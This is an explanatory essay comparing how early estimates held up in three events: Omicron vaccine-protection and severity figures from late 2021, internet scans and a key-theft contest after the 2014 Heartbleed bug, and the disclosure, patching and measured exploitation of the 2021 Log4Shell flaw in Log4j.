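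Ferguson and colleagues also estimated protection against Omicron indirectly in Report 49, and their calculation shows how sensitive such estimates can be to the figure used for Delta. They first measured how much more often boosted people turned up among Omicron cases than among Delta cases. For people with two Pfizer doses and a Pfizer or Moderna booster, the ratio was 4.07. They then multiplied this ratio by the share of Delta risk that remained after vaccination to get the share remaining for Omicron. One study put effectiveness against Delta at 88.6%, which leaves 11.4% of the risk and gives 54% protection against Omicron. Another put it at 94.3%, which gives 77%, so a difference of less than six points in the Delta figure changed the Omicron estimate by 23 points.

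By mid-January, UKHSA epidemiologists had data on nearly 887,000 Omicron cases. They estimated that a Pfizer booster after two Pfizer doses gave 67% protection in the first few weeks, but only 46% after ten weeks. Boosted patients in the December study were a median of 41 days past their booster, so the study could not have detected most of this decline. Its estimate for recent boosters was roughly right, and it stated that the duration of protection was unknown.

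Protection against hospitalization held up better, as most experts had expected before they could measure it. UKHSA later estimated it at around 90% after a Pfizer booster, falling to 75% after ten to fourteen weeks, but at only 25% to 35% for people more than 25 weeks past their second dose. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation* (Stowe, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) reported a steeper decline after a third dose among adults under 65 when counting patients admitted through emergency care, from 82% to 54% by 15 weeks or more. WHO's November 28 statement that vaccines "remain effective" against severe disease was therefore right for people with a recent booster but too optimistic for many who had stopped at two doses.

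### Severity

Early reports from South African hospitals were encouraging, with fewer patients needing intensive care or a ventilator than in earlier waves. A study of the first three weeks of Gauteng's outbreak found less vaccine protection but fewer people in hospital, according to *South Africa Omicron study finds drop in vaccine protection, fewer hospitalized*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

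It was hard to tell whether the virus had become milder or the population better protected. Cele and colleagues pointed out that South Africans had been through three waves and a vaccination campaign, so more of them had some immunity than in any previous wave. Immune escape can make a variant look milder because it adds infections among people whose remaining immunity keeps them out of the hospital. Those infections lower the average severity even if the virus is just as dangerous to people with no immunity.

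In Britain, the delay between infection and hospitalization caused a different mistake. On December 10, UKHSA said that no Omicron case had yet led to hospitalization or death, but that it had too little data to assess severity. Clive Dix, a former chair of the UK Vaccine Taskforce, nevertheless said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UKHSA omicron variant technical briefing* that the data gave "confidence that omicron is less virulent (low numbers but no hospitalisations)." Hospital records available eleven days later showed that, for each day from December 5 to December 9, some of the people who tested positive that day had stayed overnight in hospital. Dix turned out to be right that Omicron was milder, but the lack of hospitalizations by December 10 was weak evidence for that conclusion.

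Report 49 included a first statistical comparison of hospital visits among people infected with Omicron and with other variants. After adjusting for age, region, date and other factors, Ferguson and colleagues found that the odds of a hospital visit with Omicron were 0.95 times those with Delta, which is practically no difference. The unadjusted rates differed by a factor of four. Of 15,087 people with probable Omicron infections, 24 had gone to hospital (0.16%), compared with 1,392 of 208,947 people with other variants, mostly Delta (0.67%). The adjustment mattered because Omicron had spread first among Londoners and people aged 18 to 29, and many of its cases were very recent.

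With only 24 hospital visits, the 95% range ran from 0.61 to 1.47, so the data were compatible with odds anywhere from 39% lower to 47% higher. The team acknowledged that hospital data were very limited, but its summary said the results suggested "at most limited changes in severity." That was too strong, because a reduction of more than a third would not be limited. On December 20, the team added a warning to the report that raw ratios of hospital visits to cases give no information on severity by themselves.

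Two days after that warning, *Hospitalisation risk for Omicron cases in England* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2021), published as Report 50, analyzed 200 Omicron hospital visits, up from 24. It compared Omicron and Delta patients of the same sex, ethnicity, region, ten-year age band and vaccination status who had taken their tests on the same day. Matching by day was essential because the typical Omicron patient had had much less time to become seriously ill. About half of the Omicron cases from the first two weeks of December came from the last two days of that period, compared with 12% of the Delta cases.

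The table shows how each correction changed the estimate. The raw ratio is the report's hospital visits divided by its cases, and the other figures are the team's own.

| Comparison of Omicron with Delta | Any hospital visit | Stay of at least one night |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 0.31 | — |
| After matching patients | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) |
| After also allowing for unrecognized reinfections | 0.89 | 0.72 |

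With matching alone, the apparent reduction in hospital visits fell from 69% to 25%. The last row depends on unrecorded infections. Among the Omicron cases, 13% were known reinfections. The team assumed that community testing had caught only a third of past infections, in which case another 26% were reinfections that looked like first infections. The team estimated that a reinfected person had about 43% of the risk of someone infected for the first time. Including that many lower-risk people reduces the group's average risk by about 15%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.85 to correct for this gives 0.88, very close to the 0.89 in the report.

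Looking only at unvaccinated people did not remove the effect of past infection. Their risk of a hospital visit appeared to be 41% lower with Omicron than with Delta, but 19% of the unvaccinated Omicron patients were known to have been infected before. If testing had missed two in three past infections, the true share would have been more than half.

The two Imperial reports are more consistent than their headlines. A ratio of 0.75 lies within Report 49's range of 0.61 to 1.47, so the additional patients mostly narrowed the estimate. The definition of hospitalization also mattered, since many patients in the main analysis went home the same day. Visits for unrelated reasons, such as a broken leg in someone who happened to test positive, occur about equally with either variant and pull the ratio toward 1. This may be one reason overnight stays showed a larger difference.

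Nyberg and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2022) confirmed in a much larger English cohort that Omicron patients had a lower risk of hospital admission and death than Delta patients. *Attenuated fusogenicity and pathogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* added laboratory evidence that the virus itself had become less harmful, which is hard to establish from hospital records alone.

A milder virus was still a serious threat to hospitals. If cases double every two days, their growth cancels out a 41% reduction in overnight hospital stays in about a day and a half. In Imperial College London's *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England*, Neil Ferguson warned that demand on health services could keep rising if cases continued to grow at their recent rate.

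### A British projection from December 10

Along with its vaccine estimates, UKHSA projected that if growth continued at its current rate, Omicron would account for more than half of COVID-19 infections by mid-December, and Britain would have more than a million infections by the end of the month.

The cases in Report 50 show that the first part of the projection was right almost to the day. Omicron made up 19% of English cases with an identified variant on December 10, 41% on December 13 and 53% on December 14. The projection extended less than a week ahead, and it concerned the ratio between two variants, so it did not depend much on what fraction of infected people got tested.

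The projection of a million infections is harder to check. By December 29, the UK Health Security Agency had counted 198,348 confirmed Omicron cases in England, but this included only cases that laboratories had identified by sequencing or genotyping. The projection covered all infections in Britain, including undetected ones. It also assumed that growth would continue unchanged, just as England was introducing new restrictions to slow the virus, so even a complete count below a million would not have proved the calculation wrong.

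## Heartbleed: measuring exposure by scanning the internet

Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, became public in April 2014. Its reach was easier to measure than Omicron's, since nobody could count the Omicron infections that British laboratories had missed. Engineers could send a harmless message to almost any public web server and learn from the reply whether the server was vulnerable.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free code library that encrypts traffic between a server and its visitors. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. A visitor could send one byte and claim to have sent 65,535, and the server would return that byte along with the next 65,534 bytes of its memory.

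Those bytes might contain other visitors' passwords or the cookies that keep them logged in. Attackers could not choose which part of the memory they received, but they could repeat the request as often as they liked, and the server's ordinary logs recorded nothing unusual. The fix added a few lines of code to discard any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its real length.

### Two discoveries in two weeks

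The flawed version of OpenSSL came out on March 14, 2012, and no one reported the problem for two years. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reports that Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it on March 21, 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told OpenSSL's developers on April 1. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently on April 2 and reported it to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre.

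When the Finnish center contacted OpenSSL on April 7, the developers realized that two groups had found the same flaw, and they published a repaired version that day. A participant in a mailing list discussion archived by Openwall (2014) guessed that the developers thought criminals had probably found it too, since two groups already had, and that it was better to warn everyone immediately than to wait two more days. Because of the early release, Cisco, Juniper and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of the flaw along with the public, although Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had known in advance.

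### Counting vulnerable servers

The first widely quoted figure was 66%. Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug*, the website that introduced the flaw to the public, gave this as the combined market share of Apache and nginx, the best-known web server programs that use OpenSSL. The figure was a poor guide to the number of vulnerable sites because, as Netcraft explained in *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug*, many of those servers did not use encryption and others ran versions of OpenSSL without the flaw. Netcraft, which surveys the web, already had records of which encrypted sites had the heartbeat feature switched on, so it could publish a much better estimate by April 8.

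Other teams tested servers directly. Durumeric and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, adapted ZMap, an internet scanner they had already built. It sent each server an empty heartbeat message with a stated length of zero. A repaired server ignores this message, while a vulnerable one answers with a little random filler, so the test revealed the flaw without reading any private memory. A flaw buried inside other software, such as Log4Shell, cannot be mapped this easily.

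Robert Graham of Errata Security also adapted a scanner he had already written and described his overnight results in *600,000 servers vulnerable to heartbleed* (2014). The table includes an earlier scan by the security researcher Mustafa Al-Bassam, which Durumeric and colleagues report.

| Date in April 2014 | Who counted | What they examined | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Netcraft | Encrypted sites in an existing survey | 17.5%, or about 500,000 certificates |
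| 8 | Al-Bassam | Encrypted sites among the 10,000 most popular | 630 of 4,317 (15%) |
| 8–9 | Errata Security | Encrypted servers at public addresses | 615,268 of 28.6 million (2%) |
| 9 | Durumeric and colleagues | Encrypted sites among the million most popular | 11% |
| 9 | Durumeric and colleagues | Encrypted servers at a random 1% of public addresses | 5.9%, or about 2.0 million in total |

Much of the variation comes from counting different things, since a popular site may run on many servers and some servers may host no site that anyone visits. But the two scans of public addresses should have agreed more closely. Both imply roughly 30 million encrypted servers, yet the later scan found three times as many vulnerable ones, even though owners had had more time to fix them, so Graham's scan probably missed many. The Michigan team's log, Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014),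 supports the higher figure, since complete scans about a week after disclosure still found 1.4 million vulnerable servers.

The Michigan scanner also had an error that made it record a server as safe instead of unknown when a test timed out. By comparing repeated scans, the team later estimated that this had happened for between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts, so its counts of vulnerable servers are somewhat too low.

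Even an accurate count of vulnerable servers is a poor measure of harm, because a scan counts a server that shows only a default page the same as one that handles a bank's logins. On April 9, ten networks contained more than half of the vulnerable servers, and in several of those networks the servers displayed only the default page of a new Apache installation.

### What the two-day delay cost

Durumeric and colleagues started scanning 48 hours after disclosure, and by then many owners had repaired their servers. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable. Only five still were when Al-Bassam scanned them 22 hours after disclosure, and none were when Durumeric's team began. The team could measure how many sites were vulnerable on April 9 but had to infer the number for April 7, the day of disclosure.

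*The Matter of Heartbleed* estimates that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites among the top million were vulnerable before the disclosure. The upper limit is based on a scan from April 9, when 60% of these sites supported heartbeats and 91% of those ran server software known to use OpenSSL. If all of them had been vulnerable, the share was 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55%. The lower limit is based on a survey from before the disclosure, in which 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had added in the same version as the flaw. Of those sites, 72.7% ran the relevant server software, which gives 0.326 × 0.727, or about 24%.

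The final estimate, published seven months later, was therefore 24% to 55%. A scan in the first hour would have narrowed this range considerably, and later analysis could not fully replace such a scan. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) used a different method, which recognizes repaired servers by the features they still support. It found that 28.6% of the certificates it examined from popular sites were used by servers that had probably once been vulnerable. This suggests that the true figure was nearer the bottom of the range, although 28.6% is a share of certificates, not sites.

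### Could attackers steal private keys?

Experts agreed that Heartbleed exposed passwords, but they disagreed about whether it also exposed private keys. A private key is a secret number that a website uses to prove its identity. A thief who has it can impersonate the site and, with many server configurations of the time, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. If keys were safe, site owners could repair their software and ask users to change their passwords. If not, every affected site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that ties a key to a site's name.

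Codenomicon reported from the start that it had attacked its own servers from outside and stolen their keys. On his blog, Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told readers to assume that everything in memory was compromised, and rated the flaw 11 on a scale of 1 to 10. He thought the probability was "close to one" that several intelligence agencies had already taken every target's keys.

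Graham argued the opposite on April 9, in Errata Security's *Why heartbleed doesn't leak the private key [retracted]* (2014). He reasoned that the flaw could expose only memory that a program had finished using, and that programs keep their keys in use. Other programmers objected within hours, and Graham withdrew the argument, explaining that he had misread the code. An experienced specialist got the bug's consequences wrong even though the code was public and the bug was simple.

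Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many other sites, had better evidence for doubting that attackers could steal keys. *Answering the Critical Question* (Cloudflare, 2014), published on April 11, reports that the company's engineers attacked a test server and searched gigabytes of the returned memory without finding a key. The engineers also had an explanation. The server program nginx loads its key when it starts, which puts the key at a low address in memory. Heartbeat messages arrive later and land at higher addresses. Because the flaw only reads upward from the message, it should never reach the key. They concluded that stealing keys from most nginx servers was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible."

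The engineers acknowledged that failing to find a key did not prove that nobody could. They had already begun replacing their customers' certificates as a precaution. They also set up a deliberately vulnerable server and invited anyone to steal its key.

Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, succeeded the same day, after sending at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre followed 50 minutes later with about 100,000 requests, according to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*. Cloudflare reported that the first success took about nine hours, while The New York Times' *Study Finds No Evidence of Heartbleed Attacks Before the Bug Was Exposed* (2014) reported eleven.

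It was unclear at first how general the result was, because Cloudflare had restarted the server during the contest, which might have briefly exposed the key. Rubin Xu, a Cambridge doctoral student and the third winner, largely removed that doubt in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*. Cloudflare had been right that the original key was out of reach. But OpenSSL used parts of the key whenever a visitor opened a secure connection, and it left some of them in memory that heartbeat replies could expose. Of 10,000 replies Xu had collected, 242 contained a fragment large enough to reconstruct the whole key.

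This also explained why Cloudflare's own tests had failed. Cloudflare later wrote that its test server had few visitors, so OpenSSL had left few fragments to find. The contest server was busy, partly because many people were attacking it. The company now estimated that a dedicated attacker could steal a key within two hours.

### Why the contest worked

The experts had argued for four days about whether keys could be stolen, and the contest settled the question in less than one. A single stolen key was enough to prove that theft was possible, while even many failed attempts would have proved little. The proof was also easy to check without trusting Indutny's reputation or following his reasoning, because only someone with the key could impersonate the site. Codenomicon had been right all along, but Cloudflare could still write on April 11 that there were no verified reports of exposed keys.

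The contest also drew people who tried methods that Cloudflare's staff had not. Most winners searched for a complete secret prime number, from which they could calculate the key, while Xu used a mathematical technique that needed only part of the prime. Cloudflare eventually listed 14 winners.

The open contest settled the question only because someone succeeded. If nobody had succeeded in a week, Cloudflare's theory would have looked stronger but remained unproven. The first success also did not show how easy theft was. On April 12, Schneier added to *More on Heartbleed*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that stealing a key was possible but seemed much harder than people had first thought. Cloudflare's two-hour estimate soon cast doubt on that impression.

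The result prompted others to check their assumptions. Akamai, another large web traffic company, had assured customers that its modified software protected their keys. It withdrew that assurance over the weekend because the modification protected only three of the six numbers that make up a key, Dark Reading reported in *Akamai Withdraws Proposed Heartbleed Patch*.

### Had anyone used it before?

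Codenomicon said it did not know whether anyone had exploited Heartbleed. Attacks left no trace in server logs, but a few institutions had kept recordings of their raw network traffic. In a normal heartbeat exchange, the reply is as long as the request. An attack produces a longer reply, which is visible in the recordings even when the contents are encrypted.

Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, two other research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud, and found no attacks before disclosure. The first attack came from a computer at the University of Latvia, 21.5 hours after the announcement. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources, but about two-thirds came from two popular services that let people test websites for the flaw.

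This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the whole internet for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods, but those periods were short. Even the longest set of recordings, from the Berkeley laboratory, covers only about 150 of the roughly 750 days between the flawed version's release and the disclosure. The recordings would also have missed a careful attacker. Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the study, told Tech Monitor that an attacker who knew of the flaw early would have gone after a few valuable targets instead of scanning widely.

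Two reports, however, suggested that the flaw had been exploited before it became public. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that a network operator, Terrence Koeman, had found messages recorded in November 2013 that were identical to those in a widely circulated demonstration of the attack. They came from addresses that seemed to belong to a network of computers recording online chat rooms. EFF thought that earlier use was starting to look likely, but asked other operators to look for the same pattern. A similar report from another company had probably been a false alarm caused by Graham's scanner. In the second report, Bloomberg News cited two unnamed sources who said that the US National Security Agency had exploited the flaw for two years. The agency and the White House denied it.

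Attacks after disclosure are better documented. Within a week, Canada's tax agency reported the theft of about 900 people's social insurance numbers. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* describes a later breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

### Repaired software, old keys

Nobody could rule out earlier theft, so it was safest to treat every key on a vulnerable server as stolen. Owners had to patch the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it, but most only patched the software.

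Only 10% of the popular sites still vulnerable on April 9 replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable servers were repaired in that time. Fourteen percent of the sites with new certificates kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Zhang and colleagues found a higher replacement rate, 27% after three weeks, probably because they included sites whose owners had acted in the first two days. Even so, 87% of the certificates that Heartbleed had put at risk had not been revoked.

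Durumeric and colleagues suspected that many owners skipped the extra work because theft of their keys was only a possibility. Ignorance of the flaw was probably a smaller problem. In late April the team emailed a random half of the network operators who still had vulnerable servers and left the other half for later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the second. Yet all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Many had missed some of their machines or did not control them.

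Sites that replaced a certificate without revoking the old one could also remain at risk long after the flaw was fixed, because anyone who had stolen the old certificate's key could use it to impersonate the site. Northeastern University's *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reported that 60% of the owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed did not revoke the old one. A fifth of those old certificates would remain valid for at least two more years unless their owners revoked them later.

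## Log4Shell: a flaw understood in hours whose reach took months to map

Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component called Log4j, became public on December 9, 2021. Specialists understood within hours how an attack worked and how easy it was. But they could not estimate how many systems were vulnerable as quickly as researchers had for Heartbleed, when an estimate for web servers was possible two days after the flaw became public, because Log4j was deep inside thousands of other products and many organizations did not know whether they were running it.

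The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a panel of government officials and security executives, approached nearly 80 organizations and individuals over 90 days and relied on their voluntary cooperation. Several members worked for agencies and companies that had helped lead the response, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

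### How a log entry could run an attacker's code

Most programs keep a log, a running record of events that engineers consult when something breaks. Log4j writes these records for programs written in Java. A website might use it to record every failed login, along with the username the visitor typed.

Log4j could also replace placeholders in a log entry with information such as the machine's Java version. In July 2013 a user proposed a new kind of placeholder based on JNDI, a standard Java feature for retrieving data and program objects from a directory. The volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted the proposal. The directory could be on any computer on the internet, and its reply could direct Java to download and run code.

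Log4j filled in placeholders wherever they appeared, including in text that strangers had typed. An attacker could therefore enter a username containing a placeholder with the address of a server they controlled. The website would log the failed login, Log4j would contact the attacker's server, and Java would load whatever code came back. That code ran with the same permissions as the website's own software. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the target had to click on anything.

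Each step in Log4Shell used a feature that worked as intended, whereas Heartbleed came from a programming mistake, a missing length check. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the problem, though an extensive audit might have. The Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. Researchers demonstrated attacks through JNDI at a security conference in 2016, and the placeholder stayed in Log4j for another five years.

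### Hidden inside other software

Programmers build on packages that other people have written, and those packages rely on further packages. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, a large public collection of Java packages, and found on December 16 that 35,863 of them, more than 8%, depended on the affected Log4j code. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) cites a later Google figure of 17,000 packages, or 4%. The figure probably fell because Google had first counted packages that used either of two Log4j components, only one of which contained the flaw. So a week after disclosure, even a careful count of a collection that was easy to search was about twice too high.

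Most of these packages used Log4j only indirectly. The flaw was more than one level down in over 80% of them, and five levels down in a majority, according to Google's analysis as quoted by corbet (2021) in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)*. A developer five levels away from Log4j had probably never chosen to use it, and might have to wait for four other teams to update their packages in turn.

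Even a perfect count of packages would not have shown how many machines ran them. By December 13, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was warning that the flaw probably affected hundreds of millions of devices. That same week, the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j, declined to give a number, writing in its FAQ, *Apache Log4j CVEs*, that any figure would be "most likely wrong by a wide margin." Seven months later, the Board also wrote that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected, but it had no count to support the figure.

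### From a private email to an emergency directive

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw and emailed Apache on November 24. The email described the problem, identified the faulty code and included a working demonstration, so the mechanism was clear from the first report.

Log4j had so many users that Apache's developers thought it impractical to warn them all while keeping the flaw secret. They also worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, so from late November anyone could read the proposed changes. They added the fix to the main code on December 5 and tagged a test version the next day, but they did not issue a security warning.

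On December 9, the Alibaba engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. The company had analyzed the test version of Log4j in the post, so the Board thought someone might have discovered the flaw by studying the repair, but it could not confirm this. Apache released the repaired version, 2.15.0, early, on December 10. That day, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0. On December 17, CISA issued an emergency directive that gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw.

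The top score came one day after public disclosure and 16 days after Chen's email. The directive came eight days after the disclosure and 23 days after the email. Before the disclosure, Cloudflare saw someone use the flaw on December 1 and Cisco saw an attempt on December 2, according to Hiesgen and colleagues. A company that told the Board about activity on those two days thought it looked like a test of Chen's demonstration. The Board examined classified and public information and found no other evidence of attacks before December 9.

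### Four repairs in eighteen days

The December 10 release was the first of four. The table gives severity scores from *Security*, the Apache Software Foundation's current list of known flaws, and the original score for the December 14 flaw.

| Disclosed in December 2021 | What an attacker could do | Severity score | Version with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Run code on the target | 10.0 | 2.15.0 |
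| 14 | Run code on the target, if Log4j had certain unusual settings | 3.7, then 9.0 | 2.16.0 |
| 18 | Crash the program, if Log4j had certain unusual settings | 5.9 | 2.17.0 |
| 28 | Run code, if the attacker could already change Log4j's settings | 6.6 | 2.17.1 |

Version 2.15.0 stopped Log4j from filling in placeholders in log messages by default. It also limited JNDI connections to the machine running Log4j, so that Log4j would no longer contact an attacker's server. But placeholders still worked in the settings that define the format of each log line. Some administrators used them there to insert values such as a visitor's login name, and if that name contained a JNDI placeholder, Log4j would still act on it.

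Apache initially thought an attacker could use this gap only to disrupt a program, since JNDI could no longer reach other computers, so it scored the flaw at 3.7 as a denial-of-service problem. Researchers then found ways around the restriction and ran their own code on several operating systems. Apache raised the score to 9.0 on December 17, three days after the flaw's disclosure, according to Kudelski Security (2021).

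Both scores rate the attack as difficult, because it works only with unusual settings, but they differ in the expected consequences. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* shows that the original score was based on a limited loss of service and no loss of data, while the revised one was based on an attacker being able to read data, alter it and shut the system down. Apache's developers had correctly located the flaw but had assumed that their new safeguard would work.

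Some of the early advice also failed. System owners who could not upgrade immediately could turn off placeholders in messages by changing a setting. Apache later found other parts of the code that still processed them, and listed this measure as "discredited". Deleting the JNDI component from Log4j worked better, because it removed the means of fetching outside code. In version 2.16.0, the developers removed support for placeholders in messages and switched JNDI off by default.

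Engineers who had worked through the first weekend to install 2.15.0 had to upgrade again the following week, and then again. The Board blamed the later flaws for confusion and "patching fatigue." They were much less dangerous for most users, but each took time to assess.

### Known at once, and unknown for months

By December 10, anyone who followed the subject could learn how Log4Shell worked and how easy it was to use. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, called exploiting it "unbelievably simple" that day. The severity score of 10.0 also reflected how easy an attack was, since it required neither an account on the target nor any mistake by its users. These early assessments of the mechanism and potential severity held up.

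A severity score measures the flaw itself, however, so it is the same for a bank's payment system as for a forgotten test server. To know their own risk, organizations had to find their copies of Log4j, and most had no list of them. Apache does not know who uses its software. Ordinary security scanners often missed Log4j when it was part of another component, and buyers of commercial products had to wait for the sellers to check. On December 13, CISA started a public list of affected products with help from the Dutch government's cybersecurity center and an independent researcher, and other researchers added to it.

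The Board spoke with groups representing organizations that already used software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. None reported using the lists to find vulnerable copies of Log4j, though the lists should have made that search much easier. They described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers and were hard to search automatically. Apache now publishes such lists with many of its logging releases, which show what Log4j itself contains. In December 2021, however, people needed to know which products contained Log4j, and only the makers of those products can supply that information.

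The search took a lot of work. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about as much as 16 people work in a year. The organizations that coped best already had records of their systems when the flaw appeared.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Nobody could easily tell who was exploiting Log4Shell either. Researchers testing whether a server is vulnerable and attackers trying to exploit it both send it a placeholder containing the address of a computer they control, then wait to see whether the server contacts that computer. If it does, a researcher's computer only records the contact, while an attacker's sends back harmful code. A security team never sees which of these happens if it blocks the first message or its server is not vulnerable.

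Hiesgen and colleagues studied this traffic with network telescopes, which are blocks of internet addresses that host no services. Almost all traffic to these addresses comes from scans. The team monitored four blocks of 256 addresses, three in Europe and one in the United States, during December 2021 and January 2022. They classified senders as malicious, benign or unknown, mainly using a commercial database of known scanners.

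The American telescope received its first scan late on December 9, from a sender the database listed as malicious. The first scan in Europe arrived 16 hours later and came from a legitimate security company. Scanning peaked about a week later. On December 19 and 20, the American telescope recorded more than 40,000 messages a day, 80% of them from a single address in Russia that the team classified as malicious. Two days later, a different address at the same Russian hosting company began sending most of the traffic. Its messages also tried to collect the target's name, operating system and Java version. The team found no direct attempt to run code and left the sender as "unknown."

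Estimates from companies with more data also differed. Akamai judged that 57% of the exploitation it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources, while another company told the Board that security firms and researchers made many of the first attempts. Both could be right about their own customers' traffic. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second, or about 35 million a day if the rate held steady. That count includes attempts by people who meant no harm, and it doesn't measure how often the attack worked.

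The malicious share of scans rose as researchers lost interest. Hiesgen and colleagues saw benign scans only in the first weeks, while malicious ones continued at a lower rate. In a follow-up, *The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), they found that scanning returned in waves throughout 2022 and that most of the malicious activity appeared to come from a single entity. So even a count of only malicious messages would have been a poor guide to the number of attackers.

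### Less damage than many experts predicted

The first public warnings were severe. On December 13, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called the flaw "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career" and possibly the worst. The security company Dragos pointed to potential victims in electric power, water, food, transportation and manufacturing (The Washington Times, 2022).

In July 2022, the Board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also found, "somewhat surprisingly," that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. Criminals still used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and one security company investigated several ransomware cases from early 2022. Researchers also saw government-backed hackers using it. CISA listed the flaw among the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021, although it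 was public for only the last three weeks of that year.

Easterly's remark was about the flaw's severity, so a lack of disasters does not refute it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, a two-page summary, still ranked Log4j among the most serious software vulnerabilities in history. The expectation of widespread damage was less accurate, but it is hard to say by how much because the Board did not identify the experts or quote any numerical forecasts.

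One explanation is that the defense worked. Security staff around the world gave up weekends and holidays to patch systems. Those who could not patch blocked suspicious messages or stopped their servers from making the outside connections that the usual attack needs. One assessment in ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* credited safeguards that organizations already had. Israel's cyber agency counted about 3 million attempts and told the Board that it had quickly dealt with those that succeeded. But the Board found that many organizations had not finished patching after seven months, so patching alone cannot explain why so few of them reported serious harm.

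Another possibility is that much of the damage went unreported. Many organizations did not record whether attackers had used Log4j, and few had to report it. The Board acknowledged that this made its conclusion difficult to reach. Verdict describes criticism from a vendor's chief trust officer, who found it hard to believe that a flaw in such widely used software had done no real damage to critical infrastructure. Poor reporting could easily hide data theft by a careful spy, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of power cuts or contaminated water, which people would notice. US intelligence agencies also told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its findings.

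The experts may also have overestimated the danger by treating every copy of Log4j as an easy target. An attacker had to find text that would be logged, and this differed from product to product. Some of the best-documented attacks were on products such as VMware Horizon, which gives employees remote access to their desktops, and MobileIron, which manages mobile phones. Attackers who worked out a method for one of these could reuse it on every customer. Many other programs contained Log4j but may have offered no convenient way in.

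The evidence supports some role for both defense and overestimation. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because there are no figures for how many systems were vulnerable, how many were reached by attackers, or how many were broken into.

### Attempts continued through 2025

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to survive for a decade or longer. The longest record since then comes from *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), which monitored 209 unused IP addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025 and recorded 704,407 connections carrying a Log4Shell attack.

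The number of attempts peaked in 2023, more than a year after disclosure. That peak is weak evidence of a growing threat, because six addresses in Poland sent about 95% of that year's traffic and more than half of the total for all four years. In 2025, nearly 99% of the traffic came from 24 addresses in Germany. The team describes a shift from mass scanning to more targeted probing, but its data fit that description poorly, since the Polish scanners covered the monitored addresses fairly evenly and none of those addresses had anything to target. A few automated programs left running could produce much the same pattern.

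About 93% of the attempts included instructions to run commands or download further software, so most went beyond testing for the flaw. The addresses hosted no services, so none of the attempts could succeed, and the study cannot show whether the Board underestimated the damage. It does show that some people were still sending the attack nearly four years later. Singh and colleagues also cite a December 2023 news report that about 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable. Both findings are consistent with the Board's forecast, although most of the decade has yet to pass.

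### Why Heartbleed was easier to map

OpenSSL handled the first messages a server exchanged with any visitor, so one harmless message was enough to test for Heartbleed. Log4j ran deeper inside the server's software, so a tester had to guess which text the program would log. Scanners that reached the American telescope tried 157 fields of a web request. A server that did not respond might be safe, might log some other field, or might be behind a firewall that had blocked its reply.

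Attempts to exploit Log4Shell were easier to see, however, than Heartbleed attacks, which left no trace in ordinary server logs. Log4Shell attacks contained recognizable text, and although attackers soon learned to disguise it, security companies counted millions of attempts within days. Despite all these recorded attacks, there was no reliable estimate of how many systems were exposed, whereas Heartbleed's exposure had been well estimated even though there was little evidence about early attacks.

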